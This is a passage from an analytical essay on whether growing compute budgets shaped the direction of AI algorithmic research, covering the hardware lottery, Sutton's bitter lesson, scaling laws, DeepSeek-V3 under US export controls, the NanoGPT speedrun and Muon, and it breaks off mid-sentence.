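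The main AI programming languages, LISP and Prolog, suited systems built from logical rules, the main rival to neural networks. Hooker argues that this partly explains why the rule-based approach stayed popular for so long. GPUs were developed for graphics but turned out to be good at running neural networks. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

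Once chipmakers design for neural networks, unusual ideas become more expensive to try. Capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to better handle rotated objects and the arrangement of their parts, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, which discourages anyone from building one for an unproven idea.

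A GPU lowers the price of matrix multiplication relative to other operations, which is a change in relative prices in Hicks's sense. Researchers might respond by preferring methods built from matrix multiplication even if their budgets never grew. Hooker's examples therefore support the claim that hardware influences methods, but they do not show that bigger budgets favour methods suited to large scale.

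The best evidence for a hardware lottery would be a method that does worse than its rivals on one kind of chip but better on another at equal cost. Capsule networks nearly fit this description, though they might have failed on any hardware. Evidence against a hardware lottery would be chipmakers quickly adapting to every promising idea, and they do adapt to some. Hooker notes that the first chips to support sparse networks, in which most connections are zero, had already reached the market. She concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

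### Engineering for large clusters

The engineering behind one large experiment makes the next one cheaper. Suppose software for spreading training across a thousand chips costs $5 million and each experiment costs $1 million to run. The first experiment costs $6 million and each later one costs $1 million, so a laboratory that has already paid for the software has more reason to try another method that needs large-scale training.

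According to *FireCaffe* (2015), new image networks could take weeks to train on one GPU, which made training time "a key challenge at the root of the development of new DNN architectures". This problem started this kind of work, and *FireCaffe* addressed it by spreading training over a cluster. Later clusters needed specialist staff, whom Besiroglu and colleagues say academic groups often lack.

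If this mechanism is strong, laboratories with cluster software should try large methods sooner than laboratories with the same chips but no such software, and they should be slow to leave the methods the software serves. Machine translation offers evidence on both sides. In 2005 Google showed that its translation system kept improving as it trained on more text, and companies with large systems dominated the field for years. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) recounts how an academic group with modest hardware convincingly won the annual contest in translation into English in 2013, largely because KenLM, an efficient language-modeling program, let a small laboratory work at scale. Neural networks then replaced these statistical systems, despite the years of engineering behind them.

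Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) supports a planning assumption with the forecast that accumulated expertise and capital will favour today's approach, and that its continuing success will reduce the incentive to fund alternatives. *Compute Curse*, a forum post, compares the pattern to Dutch disease, in which a boom in natural gas draws workers and capital out of manufacturing. It labels the idea as speculation and accepts that slower growth in compute might have reduced overall progress without changing its direction.

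### What Sutton's "bitter lesson" claims

The best-known statement about compute and research comes from the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit computation are the most effective in the end. He based this on four historical observations:

1. Researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge of a problem into their systems.
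2. Doing so always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run the improvement levels off, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search and learning.

The program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones.

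Few people dispute that researchers built knowledge into their systems. A handful of fields can't establish that this "always" helps at first, but machine translation supports the claims that it helps early and that the gains later level off. Saphra and colleagues report that translation researchers often used linguistic structure to improve systems trained on little data. Google tested the promising methods at full scale, yet its statistical system was still a lookup table of phrases when the company retired it.

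The claim about breakthroughs is harder to assess, because Sutton chose fields in which scaling had already succeeded. His essay doesn't count the general methods that used a lot of computation and failed. The successful methods also kept some built-in knowledge. Convolution is based on the assumption that a pattern can matter anywhere in an image. According to the DeepMind report, transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions, beat convolutional networks only when they trained on far more than the million images in ImageNet. The best method therefore depended on how much data and compute researchers had.

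Sutton's history goes against induced innovation as an account of what researchers choose to study. He writes that most researchers worked "as if the computation available to the agent were constant". If they ignored the compute that was coming, it cannot have drawn them toward methods that would use it. Growing compute would instead have determined which ideas succeeded among those people had developed for other reasons, and other researchers would have taken up the successful ones afterwards.

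Sutton argues that researchers have ignored growth in compute because massively more of it arrives "over a slightly longer time than a typical research project". When computing power doubled every two years under Moore's law, a researcher could expect twice the compute by the end of a two-year project. Since 2010, the training compute of notable models has grown 4.4× a year, or about 19-fold in two years. Ignoring growth of that size is a much bigger mistake, so researchers may have started to plan for it even if Sutton is right about earlier decades.

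There are some signs that larger compute budgets have changed what researchers work on. Saphra and colleagues say that translation researchers realized in the 2000s that they had neglected Moore's law for too long, and caught up within a few years by training on up to 2 trillion words or word fragments. Saphra and colleagues advise today's researchers to "follow the hardware" and explore methods that might work well on future machines. Researchers who take that advice, or Sutton's, let expected compute guide their choice of projects. But advice is weak evidence of what researchers do, and it would be unnecessary if they all already followed it.

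### Did budgets come first?

AlexNet (2012) ran on GPUs, which already existed for reasons unrelated to AI, because video game players had paid for their development. This makes it the closest parallel in AI to the cotton blockade. But AlexNet's main components were decades old, so this was mostly a realisation effect, in which cheap computation made existing ideas work.

Larger compute budgets and new network designs both followed AlexNet's success. The DeepMind report cites an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. *FireCaffe* describes a race to develop new designs after AlexNet, but attributes it to everyone competing on the same fixed set of images, which made a better design the main way to improve accuracy. Researchers would have had that motive even if they hadn't expected larger budgets.

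The transformer was introduced in 2017, after parallel chips but before huge compute budgets. Its inventors said they wanted a network that could train in parallel, which the LSTM could not do. This was a response to the kind of chip they had, as Hooker's account would predict, and a researcher on a fixed budget would have wanted the same thing. They trained every model in their paper on one machine with eight GPUs. Three years later, training GPT-3 took about 7,500 times as much compute as all of those experiments together. The inventors may not have intended the transformer's widening advantage over the LSTM.

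**Scaling laws, 2020–2022.** The growth in budgets clearly came before the research on scaling laws. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues had found smooth relationships between data, model size and error in several tasks, including language modelling. Kaplan's larger 2020 study built on this work and related the loss of language models to compute, data and model size, with trends spanning six orders of magnitude. By then the largest runs had been growing for years. Hoffmann's 2022 revision showed how to get a better model from the same compute. According to the DeepMind report, researchers paid more attention to using compute efficiently as the amount devoted to training grew.

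This is the best evidence that compute budgets affect the direction of research. A rule for dividing a growing budget between parameters and data is of little use to someone whose budget will stay the same, and correcting a mistaken rule is more valuable for larger training runs. The result also fits the formula for savings, because it gave researchers a way to waste less compute. Causation also ran the other way, since a reliable forecast of a larger model's performance makes it easier to justify paying for that model.

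**Reasoning models, 2024–2026.** In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to produce long chains of reasoning before answering. This increased the compute used at inference, when a model answers a question. In 2021 Andy Jones had already shown that board-game programs could keep the same strength with less training compute if they used more compute to search during play.

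The first reasoning models needed only a small part of the large compute budgets already in place. In an estimate of OpenAI's costs, Epoch AI assumed that training the early ones took between 1 and 30 per cent of the compute used to train their base models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with fewer chips, released its own reasoning model within months. Large training budgets may have mattered indirectly, by producing base models good enough to learn from rewards.

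OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributed this partly to competition, which left OpenAI little time to work out how to scale up the later phases of training. But OpenAI's overall compute budget kept growing. Epoch AI reports that the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Some of that growth followed the success of reasoning models, and some pays for serving customers. Budgets were growing before, during and after the invention of reasoning models, so the order of events does not show whether larger budgets led to the invention or resulted from it.

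### How much compute goes into experiments

A laboratory with more compute can also test more ideas, whatever their direction. Spending figures give some idea of how much developers value this. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. It based the estimate on press reports of documents OpenAI had shown to investors. These listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, the latter being one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. The documents relied on projections for the last quarter of the year.

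*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese companies that disclosed their costs when they went public. The runs that produced released models accounted for 9.6 per cent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. Z.ai's total research and development compute spending was $216 million and MiniMax's was $141 million, both far less than OpenAI's.

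The remaining 77 to 90 per cent is an upper limit on the share of spending that went to experiments, since it includes generating training data and training models that the companies never released. Experiments' share of the computation would be lower than their share of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to spend proportionally less on exploration because they can copy what works. MiniMax fits this expectation and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to test it.

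These figures show that developers consider experiments worth most of their research compute, but they do not show how much compute a discovery requires. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it estimates the total compute used for the experiments in the original paper and the speed of the hardware, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s).

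| Innovation | Year | Compute for the paper's experiments (FLOP) | Hardware speed (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens | 2016 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation | 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory among many chips | 2020 | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |

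The study recorded both total compute (FLOP) and hardware speed because some innovations, such as ZeRO, could be tested without training a whole model but still needed a large cluster. A quarter of the innovations used negligible FLOP. Among the rest, compute per innovation grew 2.53× a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware speed grew 2.14× a year while performance per dollar improved 1.3× a year, so researchers were using more expensive equipment as well as better chips.

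This seems to support the experiment effect, but researchers with larger machines will run larger experiments whether or not they need to. Barnett also distinguishes between compute used and compute required. About half the innovations would have fitted within the compute used to train GPT-2, or on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The training compute of frontier language models grew about 5× a year, so the compute used in a typical innovation's experiments roughly halved each year as a fraction of a frontier training run. Either many discoveries do not depend on scale, or researchers have become better at learning from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that researchers can partly make up for running fewer experiments by designing and choosing them more carefully.

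Barnett's figures leave out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale, so they understate how much compute discovery took. They also leave out methods that companies keep secret, which could matter a great deal because those companies have the largest budgets.

### Discoveries made on small budgets

Barnett's table lists the transformer at 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would now cost between about $50 and $225 under Denain and Wu's assumptions about chip speed and rental prices. This low cost supports a serious objection that large budgets can hardly have been necessary to find the field's most important invention.

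The compute budget a laboratory expects to have can still influence which discoveries from small experiments it pursues. Suppose a laboratory finds two new methods in such experiments. Method A cuts the compute requirement by a factor of 1.5 at every size. Method B cuts it by a factor of only 1.1, but tests at several small sizes suggest that this gain grows with compute $C$ as $C^{0.2}$. A laboratory that expects to stay at its present scale should develop A. One that expects a thousandfold increase in compute should develop B, whose gain would reach about 4.4×.

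This reply answers the objection logically, but it is compatible with almost any history of small discoveries. Supporting it would require evidence that laboratories dropped methods that did well in small models because they expected the advantage to shrink, or kept weak ones because the trend was good. If laboratories adopted methods according to their gains in small tests and ignored the trend, the reply would fail.

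The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give limited support to the idea that larger compute budgets lead developers to prefer methods whose gains grow with scale, because developers kept several changes to the transformer whose gains hardly varied with scale. Barnett thinks it plausible that strict limits on compute would push researchers toward innovations that are cheap to develop and suit smaller systems, but his catalogue covers only leading laboratories when compute was relatively abundant. He proposes interviewing researchers about their unpublished experiments. Interviewers could also ask which small-scale results the researchers abandoned and how much compute they expected to have at the time.

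## What researchers do when compute is scarce

Hicks's hypothesis implies that a shortage of compute should draw researchers toward methods that save it. Chinese laboratories have worked under such a shortage since the United States began restricting chip exports. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public race to train a small language model on a single machine, choose to work with limited compute.

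A laboratory can run short of arithmetic capacity, memory, or bandwidth (the rate at which chips exchange data). Methods that save one of these often need more of another, so a test of induced innovation has to check whether researchers saved the resource they lacked.

### The export controls

The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China on 7 October 2022. It tightened the rules on 17 October 2023 and again on 2 December 2024, partly to close loopholes, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). In January 2025 it announced a broader licensing framework, but *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the next administration withdrew it in May, before its main obligations took effect. The stated purpose of the controls was national security (Del Sozzo et al., *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026). Like the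 blockade of American cotton, the controls were an outside shock to the people whose work they affected.

The 2022 rules covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its leading H100 for the Chinese market. It matched the H100's arithmetic speed but could exchange only 400 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips, compared with 900 for the H100. The rules therefore made bandwidth scarcer than arithmetic for about a year, until the 2023 rules stopped sales of the H800 too.

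Chinese companies could respond to the shortage without inventing anything. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) says they stockpiled chips and found ways to use cloud services. It also cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies in which those affected by controls spent more on research and filed more patents. Those companies may have been looking for replacements for foreign technology, and the study does not show what AI researchers did. It is also uncertain how much compute Chinese laboratories had. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests that the controls gave supercomputer owners a reason to be secretive, particularly if they were using smuggled chips.

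### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek reported training V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 GPUs. Josephson compares the 2.788 million GPU-hours used for V3's final run with the 30.84 million H100 hours Meta used for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

Sparse experts, DeepSeek's form of mixture-of-experts, can explain nearly all of the difference. Most layers of V3 contain 257 small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only nine of them. A token uses 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, whereas in Llama every token uses all 405 billion. Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so V3 needed about an eleventh as much arithmetic. It also used about an eleventh as many GPU-hours, which implies that each H800 did about as much arithmetic per hour as each of Meta's H100s, despite its slower links.

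DeepSeek needed more memory and bandwidth to achieve this saving. It had to store all 671 billion parameters and send each token to the chips that held its experts and back. DeepSeek reported that this communication would have taken about as long as the computation. Its communication schedule, DualPipe, avoids most of the delay by having each chip compute for one batch of tokens while it exchanges data for another. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four machines.

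DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic for V3 with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. An H800 multiplies 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, and they take up half the space. They are also less precise, so DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale and kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision.

Latent attention mainly saves memory when people use the finished model. To produce each new token, a transformer reads numbers it has stored for every earlier token. With ordinary attention, V3 would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. Latent attention replaces these with a compressed summary of 576 numbers.

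| Method | What it mainly saves | Related work before the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse experts | Arithmetic | Google's work on sparse experts, 2017 |
| 8-bit training | Time, memory and bandwidth | Number formats from Nvidia, Arm and Intel, September 2022 |
| Latent attention | Memory when the model is in use | Google's multi-query attention, 2019 |
| Communication scheduling | Time spent waiting for data | Google's and Microsoft's work on pipelined training, 2018 |

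Only one of the four techniques, sparse experts, reduces the number of operations in a training run. An estimate of algorithmic progress in FLOP would not count the other three, although DeepSeek may have needed those most.

### Did the controls lead to these methods?

The table's last column suggests that DeepSeek was mostly improving ideas it already had access to. DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 innovations Barnett catalogued for V3. Barnett thinks even this count overstates DeepSeek's share, because developers tend to cite their own work.

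Companies with plenty of compute adopted similar methods. NVIDIA, which sells chips to most of them, says that frontier pre-training has "converged on mixture of experts". It adds that communication increasingly limits training as the compute needed per token falls. So a laboratory with unlimited H100s would also have had reason to work on communication, though DeepSeek had more to gain because its links were slower.

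The contrast with Meta is the best evidence that the shortage mattered. Meta said it chose a dense design for Llama 3 because dense models train more stably. A laboratory with only a tenth of the GPU-hours would have found that choice much harder. But Meta switched to mixture-of-experts for Llama 4 in 2025 without a comparable shortage, so compute may have affected when laboratories adopted the method more than whether they did.

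DeepSeek also had less money than Meta, which would have encouraged it to economise even without chip restrictions. An American laboratory with the same budget and unrestricted access to chips would be a better comparison.

Josephson notes that the most important methods in V3 work best at large scale. This is compatible with the idea that scarcity leads researchers to prefer methods suited to small budgets, because DeepSeek was short of compute only by comparison with its richest rivals. V3's final run took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, ten times as much as GPT-3's, which was enough for DeepSeek to benefit from methods that gain with scale. Its disadvantage against those rivals made each saving in compute more valuable.

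### A statistical study of the controls

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) tested the response across many developers. They first compared forks, the copies developers make of software projects on GitHub, in the five weeks before and after four American policy events: the three tightenings of export controls and the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which mainly subsidised chipmaking in the United States. They used projects unrelated to language models as a comparison group.

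Jin and colleagues found that, after the events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project among developers they associated with China and by 0.012 among those associated with the United States. They interpret this as a shift toward AI software that developers can run and adapt themselves.

The study could not observe where developers were, so it used the time of day, assigning forks made up to hour 17 to China and later ones to the United States. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time. If the study used it too, its Chinese series also includes Europe's working day and the American morning. The five weeks after the December 2024 controls also include the release of DeepSeek-V3, which could by itself have drawn attention to language models in China. Even without these problems, forking a project means copying it, which is closer to factor substitution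 than to invention.

The study's second test is more relevant to the direction of research. Jin and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for terms such as "quantization", "low-rank adaptation" and "GPU-hours". They sorted the matching papers into six topics, including training efficiency, memory, inference and running models on phones. For each topic $k$ and quarter $q$ they then calculated

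$$\left(CN_{kq} - US_{kq}\right) - \left(CN_{k,\,2022Q3} - US_{k,\,2022Q3}\right)$$

where $CN$ and $US$ are the numbers of contributions by authors at Chinese and American institutions. The second bracket is the gap just before the October 2022 controls. The study finds that the gap then moved in China's favour in several areas, including inference, compression and cheaper ways of adapting a trained model.

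Jin and colleagues call this an increase in China's relative emphasis on efficiency, but their formula uses counts instead of shares. Suppose each country produces 1,000 AI papers, including 100 about efficiency. If Chinese output doubles while American output stays the same, and a tenth of each country's papers are still about efficiency, the gap rises from zero to 100 without any change of emphasis. Jin and colleagues report that Chinese AI research did grow faster than American research over this period. The measure also counts each author separately, so larger teams would raise it too.

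The result is consistent with induced innovation but weak evidence for it. Dividing each count by the country's total output of AI papers would remove the largest problem. A stronger test would compare laboratories in China that had stockpiled chips with similar ones that had not.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun compete to train a language model in the least time on eight H100 GPUs, stopping when its loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28. The starting point was a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026.

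| Date | Training time |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | About 3 minutes |
| October 2025 | About 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds |
| October 2026, before Brunborg's entry | 39.9 seconds |
| 28 October 2026 (Brunborg's claim) | 6.7 seconds |

Reaching three minutes had already taken a great deal of work. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists the methods in use by mid-2025, including 8-bit numbers in the model's output layer. The contestants were under no export controls, but the rules rewarded them for every second they saved on the chips, and they chose some of the same compute-saving methods as DeepSeek.

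Most of the speedrun's progress came from methods invented elsewhere. METR classified each record with the help of an AI coding assistant and attributed a 6.7-fold improvement to imported methods, 3.0-fold to adapted ones and 1.6-fold to ideas that began in the speedrun. On a logarithmic scale, the speedrun's own inventions supplied about a seventh of the improvement. Inventions became more common as the contestants ran out of methods to borrow, accounting for one of the first 20 records and a third of the later ones.

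The contest's latest entry, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026), follows Hicks's logic unusually closely by replacing scarce GPU time with CPU time, which is free under the contest's terms. Brunborg noticed that the machine's CPUs sat mostly idle while the GPUs worked, so he used them to build a table showing which tokens usually follow a given phrase in 37 billion tokens of text. During training, the model receives the table's most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

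He reports that this cut the time by 83 per cent, slightly more than all the other records since January 2025 combined. Part of the gain comes from the table covering passages that the model probably never processes in its short training run. A large model that trains for months processes far more text, so the hints might help it much less.

The contest limits the compute in each run but not the number of runs, and testing an idea takes only a couple of minutes. Contestants can therefore test ideas more freely than a laboratory that is short of experiment compute. METR (2026) interviewed two frequent contributors and estimated from their answers that a 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of work. METR found that this effort had stayed roughly constant, although it had expected improvements to become harder to find. It calls the estimates highly uncertain.

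METR also cites two estimates that the FLOP efficiency of training a model like GPT-2 improved by 1.6× to 1.7× a year from 2019. That compounds to 27- to 41-fold over seven years, far less than the 700-fold fall in training time mentioned earlier. Much of the rest came from making the chips work faster. The yearly rate is also well below the 2.8× that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models in general. If some gains grow with scale, progress on a small model of fixed size should be slower than progress across the field. These figures are consistent with that, but the estimates also differ in their models and data.

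### Muon

Muon, the invention behind the speedrun's third record in October 2024, had the most influence outside it. Like AdamW, it is an optimiser, a method for adjusting parameters. AdamW scales each parameter's adjustment separately, whereas Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters at once. It averages recent gradients, which indicate how changing each parameter would affect the loss, into a matrix $M$. Any such matrix can be written as

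$$M = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

where $U$ and $V$ contain a set of directions and $\Sigma$ contains the strength of the update in each. A few directions usually dominate. Muon replaces $M$ with approximately $UV^{\top}$, which gives every direction the same strength, so that the model also learns from the weaker ones. Calculating $U$ and $V$ exactly would be slow. Muon approximates the result with several rounds of matrix multiplication, which GPUs do well.

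Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, reported in February 2025 that Muon needed changes to work well in larger models. Moonshot added weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, and adjusted the size of the updates for matrices of different shapes. With these changes, it found Muon about twice as compute-efficient as AdamW. It then used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as the speedrun model. This required another correction to stop some attention scores from growing out of control. Z.ai also used Muon to train GLM-4.5.

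A small budget was therefore enough to discover a method that works at very large scale, but it took Moonshot's large experiments to prove that it did and to find the changes it needed. This fits the view that large experiments matter more for validating methods than for thinking of them.

Researchers still disagree about how Muon's gain varies with compute. METR treats its benefit as growing with scale. But Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford found in 2025 that the advantage of optimisers like Muon over AdamW shrank from about 1.4× in models with 100 million parameters to 1.1× in models with 1.2 billion. If the second result holds for larger models, Muon is an example of a method that still helps at scale but whose advantage doesn't grow.

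Smaller improvements from the speedrun have spread too. Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the code on which the speedrun is based, says that many recent improvements to his nanochat project started there (quoted in Willison 2026). Nanochat beat the original GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests after about three hours of training. That is about a hundred times as long as a speedrun run took at the time, but still tiny by a laboratory's standards. The training cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for OpenAI's run in 2019.

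### The shortage of inference capacity

In 2026 the shortage spread to inference, as developers struggled to find enough chips to serve users and run coding agents. By the same reasoning, this should have moved research toward models that need less compute to run.

Such research was already well advanced. Jin and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. They also describe vLLM, a program that manages a model's stored numbers more efficiently and so serves two to four times as many requests at a similar speed. DeepSeek introduced latent attention in 2024. These advances came too early to be responses to a shortage in 2026, though their inventors may have expected demand to grow.

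The history of multi-query attention suggests that the first response to such a shortage may be to adopt old methods. Its inventors tested it in 2019, mainly on small models that had memory to spare, and its benefits were not obvious. Josephson recounts that developers adopted it as models grew and memory became a constraint. Because the method was invented years before the shortage, dating it by when it spread would give the false impression that the shortage produced it.

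Jin and colleagues' data on inference papers end in 2025, so they cannot show whether the 2026 shortage changed anything. Any later increase would have to exceed the existing trend to be evidence that the shortage had an effect.

### Direction, speed and publication

Scarcity probably changed the direction of research, but mostly in engineering and in which existing methods laboratories chose to develop. DeepSeek's work on communication fits the weakness of its chips, and the speedrun's contestants saved time, which the rules made scarce. There is little sign that either group discovered a separate family of methods useful only to people with little compute.

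There is more disagreement about whether the controls slowed Chinese research. Barnett expects them to have little effect on the rate of algorithmic progress, because China's existing hardware is probably enough for the experiments that innovation currently requires. Josephson expects them to slow progress by making the largest compute-dependent discoveries harder to find and validate. Barnett weights every innovation equally, while Josephson focuses on the few that brought the largest gains, so a laboratory could keep up in the number of innovations but still fall behind on the most important ones. If Barnett's trends continue, a typical innovation will use hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s by 2028, and limits on compute could then matter more.

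Differences in what laboratories publish make both questions harder to answer. Chinese companies have released many of their models and described how they trained them, while the leading American laboratories have kept most of their recent methods secret. Compute-saving work may therefore look like a Chinese speciality even if American laboratories do just as much of it. For example, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, the large models that METR names as users of Muon, both come from Chinese companies that publish their methods, but an American laboratory could have been using Muon for just as long without disclosing it. The controls may have encouraged Chinese companies to be open, since Jin and colleagues argue that freely available models reduce dependence on foreign technology. But China's government was already promoting open-source software in its five-year plan of 2021, before the first controls.

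## Other reasons why compute and algorithms improved together

Training compute, spending, staff and algorithmic efficiency have grown together since about 2010. This joint growth cannot show that compute budgets grew largely for reasons other than the algorithms themselves, which is the fourth premise of the argument for induced innovation. Better algorithms may have attracted the money for compute, or the same money may have paid for both the chips and the researchers who improved the algorithms.

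### Compute and the calendar

Suppose an analyst has a list of models, with each one's capability score $C$, training compute $T$ and release date $Y$ in years, and fits the regression

$$C = a + b \log_{10} T + cY$$

Here $b$ is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds, and $c$ is the number of points that each year adds at a fixed amount of compute. A year of better methods raises the score as much as multiplying compute by $10^{c/b}$, and this factor is the estimate of algorithmic progress.

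Suppose that every developer's compute grows fourfold a year, which raises $\log_{10} T$ by 0.6, and that scores rise by 12 points a year. The regression then requires $0.6b + c = 12$, and many pairs of values for $b$ and $c$ fit equally well.

| Points per tenfold compute ($b$) | Points per year ($c$) | Implied algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4× a year |
| 15 | 3 | 1.6× a year |
| 20 | 0 | None |

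Only models trained with unusual amounts of compute for their date can show which row is right, as a co-author noted in an online discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Epoch AI's 2022 study of image recognition. The co-author added that techniques for large models often do worse than older methods in small ones, so researchers have little incentive to make algorithms run well on small budgets. If so, budgets influence research in a way that makes their influence harder to measure, because few people train the small, up-to-date models that the regression needs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had a similar gap in its data, which included too few starting models at widely different amounts of compute to test whether gains depend on scale.

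Even an exact value of $c$ would show that methods improved but not why. Researchers respond to the budgets they expect across the whole field, and the methods they publish also reach laboratories with little compute. Comparing laboratories with more and less compute in the same year would therefore miss much of the effect of budgets on the direction of research. Comparing different years is also difficult, because there is only one history of about fifteen years to study, and the possible causes all grew over that period, which makes their effects hard to separate.

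### Better algorithms attract money

In early 2025, DeepSeek's efficient training led some commentators to predict that developers would buy fewer chips. An Epoch AI essay from that year argued that algorithmic progress would probably make them spend more, for two reasons.

Better algorithms can increase spending on compute in two ways. The first is the performance effect. Suppose a training run costs $100 million and the resulting model would earn $80 million with old methods but $150 million with better ones. The run is profitable only with the better methods. The second is the substitution effect, in which customers buy more AI services as they become cheaper and better, particularly where the services can replace labour.

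The essay's evidence is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while the compute needed for a given performance kept falling. Better algorithms therefore did not stop spending from growing, but they may not have caused the growth. If algorithms had not improved, spending might have risen even faster for other reasons.

The evidence from earlier computers is also mixed. The economist William Nordhaus found that the inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1 per cent in 2000, then declined after the dot-com crash. The essay suggests that buyers eventually had enough devices, since a second mobile phone is of little use to someone who already has one. Better algorithms could reduce spending on AI in the same way once most people have a model good enough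 for their needs.

Reverse causation is a serious alternative explanation because it would produce much the same pattern as induced innovation. The essay distinguishes distillation, which mainly helps more developers reach an existing level of performance, from methods such as latent attention, which should also improve the largest models. Methods that still help at the largest scale give developers the most reason to spend more. Large budgets and methods suited to them would therefore appear together even if no researcher had considered budgets.

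Cheaper hardware is the source of compute growth that depends least on AI algorithms. If performance per dollar improved 1.3× a year while training compute grew 4.4× a year, cheaper hardware accounts for a little under a fifth of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from higher spending, which depends heavily on how well the algorithms work, so premise 4 is doubtful as it stands.

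Compute budgets could have directed algorithmic research even if earlier algorithms had helped raise those budgets. The success of the transformer was one reason budgets grew, but a researcher who joined a leading laboratory in 2021 had no control over that success and faced a growing budget regardless. If causation ran both ways, compute can't explain all the progress that followed.

### More researchers as well as more chips

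Investors' money also paid for people. Cunningham and colleagues cite two- to threefold yearly growth in laboratory staff between 2023 and 2025, and Whitfill and Wu found a similar rate at OpenAI and Anthropic between 2022 and 2024. The laboratories' compute for experiments grew over the same period, so total research effort rose quickly.

Cunningham and colleagues measure the growth of research effort, $g_R$, by weighting each input's growth by its share of spending. Leaving aside the compute that runs AI assistants, this gives

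$$g_R = S_L g_L + S_E g_E$$

where $L$ stands for staff, $E$ for experiment compute and $S$ for each one's share. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute made up the rest, staff grew 2.5× a year and experiment compute grew 3.3× a year in line with the world's stock of chips, research effort grew about threefold a year. That matches the usual estimate of algorithmic progress, so growing effort could explain all of it without any change in what researchers looked for.

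The match depends on an assumption about returns to research effort, meaning the percentage by which efficiency grows when effort grows by 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues take this value to be about 1, which they calculate by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. This calculation assumes that effort produced the progress, so it cannot confirm that it did. If returns were 0.5, threefold growth in effort would yield only about 1.7-fold growth in efficiency, and the rest would have other causes.

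Staff also account for only a little over a quarter of the growth in effort in this example. Experiment compute accounts for the rest, and that share is the same as the experiment effect. The contribution of researchers is uncertain because the staff figures include all employees, including salespeople.

A larger research workforce would explain faster progress of every kind, but not a shift toward methods that need large budgets. Which methods researchers work on is therefore better evidence than the speed of progress for distinguishing workforce growth from induced innovation.

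### Laboratories with different methods in the same year

The 2024 formula of Ho and colleagues in effect treats every laboratory's methods as equally good in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, examined what happens when they differ. Ignoring model size and the loss that no model can remove, the relationship becomes

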